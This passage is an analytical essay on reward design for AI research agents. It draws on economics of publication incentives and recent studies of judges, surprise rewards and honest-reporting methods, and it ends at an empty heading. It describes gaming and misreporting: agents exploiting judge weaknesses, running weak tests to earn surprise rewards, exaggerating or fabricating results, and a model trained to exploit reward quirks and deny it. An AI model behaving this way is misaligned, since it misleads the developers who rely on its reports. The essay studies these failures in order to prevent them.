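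In the dog-breed task, for example, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a change that would lower the score. It proposed applying ten times as much regularisation, a technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Under the reward above, an agent that had proposed this change as an improvement would have received a low rating and kept it, despite being right. The next agent to suggest something similar would receive a higher rating.

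None of these three studies used its predictor to train an agent that proposes ideas, though Wen and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step. The closest existing method that Wang and colleagues describe is WMRL, which trains research agents on a language model's predictions of how well their solutions will perform. WMRL also runs some of the solutions to correct the predictions, so it is not fully result-blind.

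Judges often learn from a biased sample of records. Wen and colleagues took each pair from a single paper, and researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones. Their system did not simply favour newer ideas, but it had few examples of ambitious ideas that failed. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments themselves and recommend keeping records of those that brought no improvement.

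A judge that helps decide which experiments to run creates a further bias. If it wrongly predicts that a certain kind of idea will fail, the agent learns not to propose such ideas, nobody tests them, and no results come in to correct the judge. Developers could avoid this by testing a random share of the low-rated proposals. If the judge has rejected 400 ideas of the same kind and developers test one in twenty, they get 20 results, enough to tell a 5% success rate from a 50% one.

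An agent in training can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues examined 289 superficial features, such as how complex or specialised an idea sounds. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a feature was more prominent in the winning idea, and 68.5% when it was more prominent in the losing one. This is fairly robust for ideas that people wrote for other purposes, but an agent trained to get high scores from the judge would expose its weaknesses far more often than a fixed test does.

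Reinforcement learning can also corrupt the judge's reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes a version of the judge that was rewarded for correct predictions and for putting its reasoning in the required format. It stopped reasoning but still received the format reward. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version justified its choices by calling one idea "more recent", though the descriptions contained no dates.

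All these judges learned from benchmark scores or similar measurements. They can help estimate how likely an idea is to succeed, or how large an improvement it will bring, but people still have to decide how much the improvement matters. Rewarding calibrated forecasts, which is another way to use results, has the same limitation.

### Taste as saved computing

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, implements and runs it, then returns a report. The Researcher can propose any number of experiments until it has used 40 hours on one H100 processor or five days have passed. It receives scores on validation data, but its final grade comes from hidden test data. Twenty-four experts worked under the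 same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

The measure of taste is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = (expert's computing time to reach score *s*) / (model's computing time to reach score *s*)

where *s* is the final score of whichever did worse. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5, which averaged 2.3, was also much cheaper, at $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

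A reward based on TasteVal's score would avoid one weakness of the execution reward that Si and colleagues used. TasteVal's score depends on the final submission and the time spent, not on the average result of the experiments. A failed experiment would lower the reward only through the computing time it used, so an agent could try a few ideas that are unlikely to work on the way to a good solution.

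Even so, the models did not produce radically new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found combinations and modifications of known methods but nothing with a new essential part. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so problems that one processor can solve in 40 hours may not require invention. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier, which reflects how quickly they reach a given score, has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

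The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When Opus 5.0 had to reason at length before each new experiment, it often wrote down a numerical prediction and a rule for stopping early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the uncertainty range included no improvement.

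TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but every task gives the model a question and a score to maximise. Removing the score from four tasks, so that models had to work out what counted as progress, cut Opus 5.0's multiplier from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that a model trained on clearly scored problems may have less of an advantage when nobody has defined success.

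### Surprise as a reward

AutoDiscovery, the system in which Agarwal and colleagues rewarded changes in a model's beliefs, needs neither a question nor a benchmark. It receives a dataset, proposes hypotheses about it and writes code to test them. Each hypothesis becomes a branch of a tree from which the system can grow further hypotheses. To decide which branch *H* to extend, it calculates

score(H) = S(H)/N(H) + C·√(2·ln N(parent)/N(H))

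where S(H) is the number of surprises found on that branch, N counts the visits to a branch, and C sets the strength of exploration. The first term favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours those the search has seldom visited. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has 100 visits. A branch with 40 surprises in 80 visits scores 0.84, and one with a single surprise in five visits scores 1.56, so the search tries the less explored branch next. The GRPO training in the study by Si and colleagues had no such term to keep it from settling on two ideas.

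With 500 tests per dataset, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and it did best on 17 of 21 datasets. The count may include discoveries that earlier ones had made predictable, because the model judges each hypothesis without remembering what the search has already found. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that, in two groups of hypotheses AutoDiscovery had labelled surprising, experts agreed that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 and 8 of 32. An agent could exploit the model's lack of memory by proposing variations on its last surprise.

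In most of the surprises, the model expected the data to support a hypothesis and they did not. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) shows the same pattern in a dataset on whether hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths, and points out that a change in a model's belief need not change anyone's understanding of the phenomenon. The pattern is welcome in that a null result can earn as much reward as a positive one, but it also gives an agent a reason to run weak tests.

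Suppose a hypothesis has an 80% chance of being true, and the agent tests it with so little data that it would detect a real effect only 20% of the time. With a 5% rate of false positives, the test gives a null result 83% of the time. A careful observer who saw a null result would lower the probability only from 80% to 77%. If the model treats "no significant effect" as a refutation, the agent is rewarded for a surprise in about five out of six tests, and in about three-quarters of those cases the hypothesis is actually true. A test with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect would give a null result only 27% of the time, so the agent would earn about three times as much reward for the worse experiment.

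Coding mistakes and faulty data cause the same problem. If a hypothesis has a 95% chance of being true and 5% of experiments give the wrong answer, half of the results that contradict it are errors. If it has a 99% chance of being true, 84% are. A surprising result is more likely to be an error than a discovery when experiments give wrong answers more often than well-founded expectations turn out to be false. Agarwal and colleagues had people check 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments, and the checkers judged 98% of the implementations faithful. If 2% of experiments give the wrong answer, 28% of the results that contradict a hypothesis with a 95% chance of being true are errors. But the check covered only one dataset, and a search that rewards surprise will keep returning to any branch where a mistake produces surprising results.

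Surprise is therefore more useful for deciding what to check than what to reward. In the example where the hypothesis has a 95% chance of being true and experiments have a 5% error rate, a second, independent experiment that also contradicted the hypothesis would reduce the probability that the first result was an error from 50% to 5%, but rerunning the same faulty code would not reduce it.

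## How far rewards should depend on results

Publication is one of the main rewards in human science, and economists have studied how much it should depend on a study's findings. Most of their models favour some dependence, even when it tempts researchers to exaggerate. But several assumptions behind that advice hold for scientists and not for research agents.

### Readers with limited attention

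In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) consider a journal whose readers act on what they learn. Readers who see no study take a default action, based on what they already believe. Reading one study leaves less time for others, and the model represents this loss as *c*. The journal should therefore publish a finding only if it is expected to improve the readers' decision by more than *c*, which rules out findings that would leave the decision unchanged.

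Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give the simplest version. Policymakers read a journal to find treatments that reduce poverty. The average treatment does no good, so they adopt one only after a favourable study. If Θ is the true effect and X the estimate, the journal should publish when

E[Θ | X] > c

A study showing that a treatment is useless stays unpublished, because nobody would have adopted the treatment anyway.

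Other decisions are a matter of degree, such as setting a tax rate. Frankel and Kasy measure the harm from a wrong choice by its squared distance from the best one. If readers' prior beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the study has standard error S, the journal should publish when

|X − μ₀| ≥ (1 + S²/σ₀²)·√c

With μ₀ = 0, σ₀ = S = 1, and a publication cost of 0.25, the cutoff is 1 and the journal publishes 48% of studies. Readers' squared error falls by an average of 0.34 per study, net of the publication cost. A result-blind journal could select studies only by their precision, and here it would publish all of them, for an average net gain of 0.25.

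The argument does not justify journals' current preference for statistically significant results. Andrews and Kasy used replications in experimental economics and psychology to estimate that journals were over 30 times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones. The rule above compares an estimate with what readers expected, not with zero, so a precise finding of no effect is well worth publishing if doctors already prescribe the drug. Selecting on results also has a drawback, because published estimates are unbiased only if the decision to publish does not depend on the estimate, as Frankel and Kasy prove.

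A finding that changes no decision today can still be useful if more studies are coming, because it keeps readers from overreacting to a noisy later result. Frankel and Kasy add a second decision, which readers make after seeing a later study. If both decisions matter equally and the later study's standard error is 1, publishing an almost perfectly precise null result is worth 0.125, compared with 0.021 for a null result with a standard error of 1. By the same reasoning, the null results from the weak tests in the shadow evaluations, which settled little, would be worth less than precise ones.

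The best rule also depends on the journal's purpose. Frankel told the American Economic Association that some results are more useful to policymakers than others. Frankel and Kasy (2020) show in their *Online Appendix* that a journal trying to reduce uncertainty for its own sake should follow the same rule as one serving policymakers. A journal that aims to publish estimates that are as accurate as possible should do the opposite and publish unsurprising ones, since extreme estimates are more likely to be far off.

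### Researchers who respond to the rule

The main model in Frankel and Kasy's paper takes the supply of studies as given. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, add a researcher who decides whether to do a study at all and, in a second version, whether to manipulate its result. A planner, who could be a journal editor, sets the rule *p*(X), the probability of publishing a result X. The audience then chooses an action *a*, which equals its best estimate of the true effect θ. The payoffs are

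researcher's payoff = p(X) − C

planner's loss = (θ − a)² + c·p(X)

where C is the researcher's cost of doing the study, as a share of the value of a publication. The planner does not pay C, but has to offer a good enough chance of publication to make the study worth the researcher's while.

If manipulation is impossible, the planner should publish every result that is at least as far from the prior mean, here zero, as

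t = min{ (1 + S²/σ₀²)·√c , |Φ⁻¹(C/2)|·√(S² + σ₀²) }

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The first expression is Frankel and Kasy's cutoff. The second is the cutoff at which the chance of publication equals C. In the example, a researcher whose cost is 0.3 will accept the 48% chance that the first cutoff provides. If the cost is 0.9, the planner has to lower the cutoff from 1 to 0.18 and publish 90% of studies, including many that hardly affect anyone's decision. The average gain falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

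An accurate but expensive study can therefore be a worse choice than a rough, cheap one. As attention becomes scarcer, the planner should shift towards cheaper studies, because expensive ones require publishing too many unimportant results. Jagadeesan and Viviano's example of a cheaper study is a medical trial that replaces its placebo group with a comparison group built from old patient records. In Frankel and Kasy's appendix, by contrast, the journal refuses imprecise studies and is more lenient with precise ones. But the appendix assumes that researchers would do some study even under the ordinary rule, so the journal is at less risk of losing them.

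### Why the best rule tolerates some manipulation

In the second version, the researcher sees the true estimate and can report a different one. Each unit of exaggeration lowers the researcher's payoff by *m*, which stands for the work involved and the risk to reputation. The planner sees only the reported figure, and readers assume it is the true estimate. Since a publication is worth 1, the researcher never gains from exaggerating by more than 1/*m*.

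If *m* is 2, a researcher will exaggerate by up to 0.5 to get published. With the cutoff at 1, everyone with a true result between 0.5 and 1 reports exactly 1. These studies make up about a quarter of all studies and a third of the published ones.

The planner can prevent this by replacing the sharp cutoff with a slope. Below a cutoff X*, the chance of publication falls steadily:

p(X) = 1 − m·(X* − |X|)

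until it reaches zero. Adding 0.1 to a result now raises the chance of publication by 0.2, but the exaggeration also costs 0.2, so the researcher gains nothing from it. However, the planner now publishes some results that are not worth the readers' attention. To limit their number, the planner raises the cutoff. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that the best rule has this form, with a cutoff somewhat above the original. The table assumes that the planner raises it to 1.2.

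| True result | Sharp cutoff at 1 | Slope below 1 | Slope below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Exaggerated to 1 and published | Honest, 20% chance | Honest, not published |
| 0.9 | Exaggerated to 1 and published | Honest, 80% chance | Honest, 40% chance |
| 1.1 | Honest, published | Honest, published | Exaggerated to 1.2 and published |
| 1.3 | Honest, published | Honest, published | Honest, published |

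The exaggeration in the last column is deliberate. A true result of 1.1 deserves publication, but under the raised cutoff an honest report of it would be published only 80% of the time. If the researcher reports 1.2 instead, readers move their action 0.05 too far, which adds 0.0025 to the squared error. This harm is small because it grows with the square of the exaggeration. Publishing the result has a net value of about 0.05, so the 20% chance of rejection after an honest report is an expected loss of about 0.01, roughly four times as large.

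Under the slope, a researcher with a result of 0.9 or 1.1 does equally well by exaggerating or telling the truth. The solution therefore depends on Jagadeesan and Viviano's assumption that indifferent researchers do whatever suits the planner, which here means that the researcher with 1.1 exaggerates and the one with 0.9 does not.

### The price of design-only publication and preregistration

Publishing studies based on their design alone would remove the motive to manipulate results. Jagadeesan and Viviano reject this as a general rule because readers would give attention to results that do not affect their decisions. In the example, publishing on design alone lowers the average gain from 0.34 to 0.25.

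They apply similar reasoning to mandatory preregistered experiments. They compare an experiment that rules out manipulation with an equally precise study that allows it but costs the researcher nothing, perhaps because the data already exist. If the experiment is cheap enough that the ordinary cutoff attracts researchers, the planner should require it. Otherwise, let G be the planner's loss from having to publish extra results to attract researchers to the experiment. The study that allows manipulation is better whenever

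G > 1/m²

This is because the planner could raise the sharp cutoff by 1/*m*, the largest exaggeration worth making. Researchers whose true results deserve publication would then exaggerate just enough to reach the new cutoff, and nobody else would gain by exaggerating that much. The planner would publish the right studies, each with an error of at most 1/*m*, so the extra squared error could not exceed 1/*m*².

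For the experiment that costs 0.9, G is about 0.065. The cheap study, which allows manipulation, is then certain to be better if researchers cannot profitably exaggerate by more than 0.25, a quarter of the prior standard deviation. If they can exaggerate by 0.5, as in the table, the condition does not determine which study is better. The comparison also favours the cheap study by assuming that it is as precise as the experiment and has no bias except what the researcher adds, though many observational studies have other biases.

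Jagadeesan and Viviano also suggest a way to pay researchers without using up readers' attention. Unsurprising results could go into a separate registry that few people read, and the researcher would receive a smaller reward R for an entry. If P is the chance of ordinary publication, the study is worth doing when P + R·(1 − P) is at least C, which means

R ≥ (C − P)/(1 − P)

This condition follows from the paper's payoff formula, though it differs from the one printed there. For the study that costs 0.9, R has to be at least 0.81 for the researcher to take part when the journal keeps its original cutoff of 1.

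Jagadeesan and Viviano leave manipulation out of this part of the paper, but the registry would reduce it too. With the registry, getting past the cutoff would earn a researcher an extra 0.19 instead of 1. If each unit of exaggeration subtracts 2 from the researcher's payoff, the largest exaggeration worth making would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.1. If a registry entry earned as much as a publication, researchers would gain nothing by exaggerating.

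### Bold failures and idle ones

A guaranteed reward has a weakness that this model leaves out, because the researcher might not work hard. In Gross and Bergstrom (2024), *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, each scientist chooses an effort *e* and a level of risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. The scientific community sees neither, only the value *v* of what the scientist publishes, and rewards it with *w*(*v*). The scientist's payoff is

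E[u(w(v))] − k(e)

where *u* is the satisfaction a reward brings and *k* is the cost of effort. Risky projects are no harder than safe ones. They fail more often but are worth more when they succeed.

When a project fails, it is hard to tell whether the project was risky or the scientist made too little effort. In a simple case that Gross and Bergstrom analyse, a project fails with probability 1 − *e*(1 − *r*), where *e* is the scientist's effort as a fraction of full effort and *r* is the project's risk. A scientist who works at full effort on a project with a risk of 0.5 fails half the time, while one who puts half the effort into a project with a risk of 0.2 fails 60% of the time. Protecting scientists from failure therefore also protects those who make little effort, but rewarding publications more to encourage effort discourages risk.

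The community could offset this by rewarding major discoveries much more. But scientists dislike risking their livelihoods, and in this model they set the rewards themselves, so they choose a compromise. In a numerical example, the average value of a published result equals the risk *r*, so expected productivity is *e*·*r*·(1 − *r*), where *e* is effort. Productivity peaks at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of 0.5. Under the rewards that scientists prefer, they choose less effort and less risk, and productivity is 0.203, about a fifth lower.

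If the community could observe effort, the conflict would disappear. It could require hard work and pay everyone the same wage, whatever they found. In the example, scientists would then reach the full productivity of 0.25 and receive a higher payoff than under any scheme based on results. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that visible effort is enough to prevent excessive caution, even if the community cannot see how much risk each scientist takes.

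This is close to a theoretical defence of result-blind rewards, but it has a gap. Taking risks is no burden to scientists in the model, so those on a flat wage are indifferent to how much risk they take, and the result holds only if they choose the level that is best for science. Gross and Bergstrom also warn that result-blind review can discourage a different kind of risk. Reviewers have to approve the plan of a Registered Report, which may disadvantage scientists whose hunches differ from mainstream opinion.

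### Tolerating early failure

Both models consider one study at a time. Over a longer period, an early failure can be valuable because it shows what to try next. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, concluded that the best way to pay for innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to reward long-term success. Manso also concluded that job security, timely feedback and a commitment to long-term pay are essential.

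In an invented example, a researcher has two periods and two methods. The familiar method works 60% of the time, and the new one has a 45% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Trying the new method first, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, produces an average of 1.23 successes, compared with 1.20 for using the familiar method twice. If the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, trying the new method first averages 0.90 successes and the familiar method 0.96, so a researcher who is paid per success will use the familiar method. If the employer instead tolerates early failure and pays only for success in the second period, trying the new method first averages 0.78 paid successes and the familiar method 0.60.

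In a laboratory experiment, people paid in this way explored more and were more likely to discover a new business strategy than people on either a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The comparison with a fixed wage suggests that tolerating failure is not enough without a reward for eventual success.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds researchers for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had shorter review cycles, more specific goals and less forgiving renewals. Azoulay and colleagues compared Hughes investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, before and after the Hughes appointments.

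Appointment as a Hughes investigator raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by an estimated 96%. Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than the weakest of their own earlier work. One would expect scientists who take bigger risks to produce more hits and more flops.

The study does not show that tolerance of failure alone caused the difference. The institute chose investigators for their promise, and although Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for past achievements, they could not adjust for everything the selectors knew. An appointment also brought money, prestige and freedom. In any case, Hughes investigators did not work under a result-blind reward, since their renewal after several years depended on what they had achieved.

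### Which assumptions hold for trained agents

These papers are about people, so applying them to research agents means arguing from their assumptions rather than their findings. The case against publishing on design alone depends on readers' limited attention, because a journal uses the same decision to reward an author and to inform readers. A developer can separate the two by giving an agent the same reward for every competent study while people read only the reports that might change a decision. This is the registry with R equal to 1. It works only if the choice of which reports people read does not affect the reward later, for instance through ratings from users who see only the exciting reports.

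Attention may also be less scarce when the readers are other AI systems. If the cost of publication in Frankel and Kasy's example fell from 0.25 to 0.0025, the cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.1 and the journal would publish 94% of studies. The best rule would then hardly differ from a result-blind one.

An agent has no livelihood to protect either. Training raises its average reward, and an agent that maximised that average would need no extra reward for taking risks. In Gross and Bergstrom's example, if the reward equalled the value of each discovery, such an agent would choose full effort and a risk of 0.5, which is the most productive choice. Training can still make an agent cautious, as it did when a model rewarded for measured performance converged on two simple ideas. But this caution comes from how training samples and scores ideas, so developers can change it without making anyone worse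 off.

A developer can also observe effort more easily than a scientific community can, because logs record how many experiments an agent ran and how much computing it used. This helps the developer tell whether an agent that failed had worked hard or done little. Computing time is an imperfect measure of effort, though, because an agent can use it on pointless repetition. Rewarding what the logs record may also lead agents to put less effort into work they miss, a problem economists study in the theory of contracts that cover several tasks.

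When effort is visible, Gross and Bergstrom's model implies that the reward should be flat. A flat reward removes the penalty for a bold project that fails, but it doesn't encourage anyone to choose one. This gap in their argument is more serious for an agent in training than for a scientist on a fixed salary, who may choose a bold project out of curiosity or ambition.

How much manipulation Jagadeesan and Viviano tolerate depends on how strongly researchers are deterred from it. A scientist who exaggerates a result risks their career and may feel guilty. An agent can change a number in a report with almost no effort, and the only deterrent that affects its training is a lower reward if a check catches the change.

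When researchers lose little by manipulating results, the chance of publication under their formula should rise with the reported result at a rate of *m*, where *m* is how much a researcher loses by exaggerating by one unit. If *m* is 0.01, a result four prior standard deviations from the mean should be at most four percentage points more likely to be published than one exactly at the mean. As *m* approaches zero, the best rule becomes almost result-blind, even though the model's main conclusion is that rewards should depend on results. If a locked evaluation script produces the result, the agent cannot change it, so *m* is very large and the sharp cutoff is best again. The reward can therefore depend strongly on verified results, but it should depend very little on results the agent only reports.

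The remaining difference is that training can't limit exaggeration as precisely as the model does. In the model, small exaggerations are harmless because each researcher exaggerates only when the true result deserves publication, and only as far as the cutoff. In training, if reports of 1.2 earn more than reports of 1.1, an agent may learn a more general habit of improving its numbers, and use it where the true result is 0.2 or where a patient's safety depends on the figure. None of these economic models includes habits, so they cover the effects of each exaggeration but leave out the harm of teaching an agent to exaggerate.

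A developer could avoid teaching the habit by making the reward rise more slowly than the penalty for exaggeration. In the earlier example, if the penalty were 2 per unit and the reward rose by 1.5 per unit, adding 0.2 to a result would gain 0.3 and lose 0.4. Honest reporting would then be strictly better than exaggerating, rather than equally good. The developer would have to reward unsurprising results somewhat more, but this wouldn't take up anyone's attention.

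## Separating the reward for honest reporting from the reward for choosing problems

A developer can avoid much of this balancing by giving one reward for an accurate report, whatever the experiment found, and a separate reward for the choice of hypothesis, based on the experiment's outcome. The developer takes that outcome from a source the agent cannot alter, such as a replication or a locked evaluation script, so a false report earns nothing extra under either reward.

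The earlier test for a result-blind reward held the agent's conduct fixed and swapped the outcome. The reward for reporting should pass that test. The reward for choice should pass another, which holds the experiment fixed and swaps the report. If *y* is the verified outcome of testing hypothesis *h*, then for any two reports *s* and *s*′

R_choice(h, y, s) = R_choice(h, y, s′)

Suppose study B earns an agent 10 points if the drug works and 1 if it doesn't, and the drug turns out to be useless. If the agent's only reward depends on its own report, it gains 9 points by claiming success. If it is rewarded separately for its choice of problem and the accuracy of its report, the replication determines the reward for choice. The agent then gets 1 point for its choice whatever it reports, and loses its reward for accuracy if it claims success.

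A developer usually cannot see what an agent believes, but a reward for accuracy still gives the agent a reason to be honest. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, an agent rewarded for true answers does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be true. This holds only to the extent that the judge knows the truth. If the agent can fool the judge, it does best by writing what the judge will accept.

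### Why one reward distorts two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of an employee's work. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers respond by spending more time on the basic skills that tests measure and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Some also cheat, like a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

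An AI agent has limited time and computing power in each run, so the more it uses to search for a better result, the less it has left to recheck numbers or document failed runs.

A short calculation shows the effect. Let *t*₁ be the effort an agent puts into finding improvements and *t*₂ the effort it puts into careful reporting. Without any reward, it puts one unit into each. The developer can measure only the first and pays α for each unit of it. The agent's cost is

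C = ½(t₁ − 1)² + ½(t₂ − 1)² + ½(t₁ − 1)(t₂ − 1)

The last term means that extra effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. The agent's best choice is t₁ = 1 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 1 − 2α/3, so raising α reduces its effort on reporting. The table assumes that a unit of effort is worth 1 to the developer if it goes into finding improvements and 2 if it goes into reporting.

| Arrangement | Effort on finding | Effort on reporting | Total value minus cost |
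|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, α = 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One agent, α = 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Two agents, α = 1 for the finder only | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |

With one agent, the best reward for finding improvements is zero, even though the developer can measure them perfectly. This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, which for an agent indifferent to risk is

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of the two kinds of effort, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of reporting rises. In the example, α = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Splitting the work helps because the finder has no reporting to neglect. It is worthwhile here if running the second agent costs less than 0.5.

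Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that an employer should make one person responsible for each task, and put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The first job should have strong incentives and the second weak ones, even if the two employees have identical abilities. For research agents, this suggests a strong reward for hypotheses that do well on a locked test, and a weaker one for judging how far the evidence supports a conclusion.

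The economists warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work, since a worker who produces goods also determines their quality. Research has the same problem, because whoever writes the code for an experiment also determines how reliable the experiment is. But work is easier to divide among language models than among people in one respect, because a developer can run another copy for the cost of the computing and control exactly which files it reads.

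### A scheme with four roles

A complete scheme could divide the work among a chooser, an experimenter, a reporter and a checker.

| Role | Sees | Does not see | Reward | When it is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser | The brief and verified results of earlier studies | Hidden test data | The value set in advance for the verified outcome, minus the study's cost | After verification |
| Experimenter | The locked plan | The chooser's arguments and forecast, hidden test data | Sound execution of the plan, whatever the result | After a check of code and logs |
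| Reporter | The locked plan, raw data and complete logs | The chooser's arguments, the verified outcome | Accuracy and completeness of the report | Before anyone sees the verified outcome |
| Checker | The plan, data, logs, report and hidden test data | The other agents' private reasoning | Agreement with later independent replications | After those replications |

The chooser first writes a work order with the hypothesis, the proposed test, the results that would count for or against the hypothesis, and a forecast. People, or a model trained on their judgements, then set a value for each possible outcome, so that the chooser can earn a reward for an informative null result.

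Next, the checker decides whether the test could tell the hypothesis apart from other explanations. If so, it locks the plan, the analysis code and the values before the first run. It can do this by publishing a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone later changes the file, its hash will no longer match the published one.

The experimenter then carries out the plan while software outside its control records every run, including the failures. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that uses such a record to count every statistical test the agent tried while debugging, and requires stronger evidence as that count rises. The agent therefore can't make a lucky result look stronger by leaving failed attempts out of the report.

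The reporter works from the raw logs and does not see the experimenter's summary. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), based on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to treat errors as signal and overrate mediocre results. For similar reasons, *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) recommends that an agent verifying a result not see the reasoning of the agent that produced it.

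Finally, the checker compares the report with the logs and sets the reporter's reward. It runs the locked test on hidden data or orders a replication only after that, so the verified outcome cannot affect the reporter's reward. That outcome determines the chooser's reward. Results in the logs may still bias the checker, so the developer also has to test it with matched reports of welcome and unwelcome findings.

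*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics laboratory that divides research in a similar way, though its agents were not trained with rewards for their roles. Several agents proposed questions independently, and a lead agent rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours. It eventually chose to study how few calibration measurements are enough to predict how quantum spins in diamond respond to sequences of microwave pulses. The lead agent set the prediction rules and acceptance criteria before the measurements. Another agent ran the apparatus and had to lock its numerical predictions before analysing the data used to test them.

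The first run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two control checks, so the lead agent ruled it inconclusive. The experimentalist agent found that the signal had drifted, including a 2.9% jump when someone switched on the room lights. The agents changed the procedure but not the criteria, and the final run passed every check.

The roles were less separate than in the scheme above, because the lead agent chose the question, worked out the theory and judged the evidence. It also relied on the experimentalist's reports, since the raw data stayed on the instrument's computer. One successful study cannot show that dividing the work caused the cautious verdict, but it does show that agents can enforce a rule even when it goes against the result they were looking for.

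### One model with two rewards

Four models cost more to run than one, so a developer may prefer to give a single model separate rewards for different parts of its output. Standard GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same weight. If a good hypothesis leads to a verified discovery and the agent exaggerates the discovery, training reinforces the exaggeration along with the choice of hypothesis. The developer could instead apply the reward for the discovery only to the text that selects the hypothesis, and the reward for accuracy only to the report.

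Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tested this method on mathematics and programming problems. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then a number for how confident it is. The words of the answer receive a reward for being correct. The confidence receives the reward

−|stated confidence − target|

where the target is a weighted average of whether this attempt was correct and the share of all attempts at the problem that were. If five of eight attempts are correct and both parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a correct attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one.

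| Training method, average of five mathematics tests | Correct answers | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Both rewards, merged | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| Both rewards, each on its own part of the text | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues explain that merging the rewards does harm because, when a model is overconfident, the change in its weights that most improves accuracy also tends to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. An earlier method that merged the rewards achieved a gap of 0.139, but only 56.5% of its answers were correct.

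Ma and colleagues write that their method keeps the reward for correctness from affecting confidence. Each reward does apply to a separate part of the text, but the same model weights produce both parts, so training on one can still change the other. The conflict between the two rewards may be worse in a research agent, because an exaggerated report can make the agent's own choice of hypothesis look better.

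### Experiments with honest reporters

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on confessions (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), in which a model gives its main answer and then writes a confession. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. The trained models seldom failed to report misbehaviour. But Dietz and colleagues point out that honesty training could, in theory, reduce performance on the main task, because the same weights produce the answer and the confession.

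Confessions also leave the original incentive in place. If the main reward goes to whoever reports the best result, an agent could invent data, collect that reward, and earn a second one by admitting the fabrication. The developer would know about the fraud, but training would still encourage it, so the main reward also has to depend on a verified result.

Dietz and colleagues separate the reporter more strictly by putting it in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, then on while the model reviews that answer and gives a verdict of pass or fail. Neither the user nor the main model sees the review. Because the adapter is off while the model writes its answer, training the adapter cannot change the answer.

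They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations.

| Reviewer | Tainted answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model itself, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

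The adapter seems to have drawn on knowledge inside the model that an outside reader lacked, since some reviews named the invented quirk. It did equally well when its training left out every topic related to reward hacking. But Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, and they report the best of two to four ways of asking for a review. Half of the test answers were tainted, and if only 5% were, about half of the reviewer's alarms would be false.

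The adapter learned from example reviews written by another model, not from a reward. A research agent rewarded for accurate reports would have more chances to learn what its judge misses.

### An experiment with a chooser

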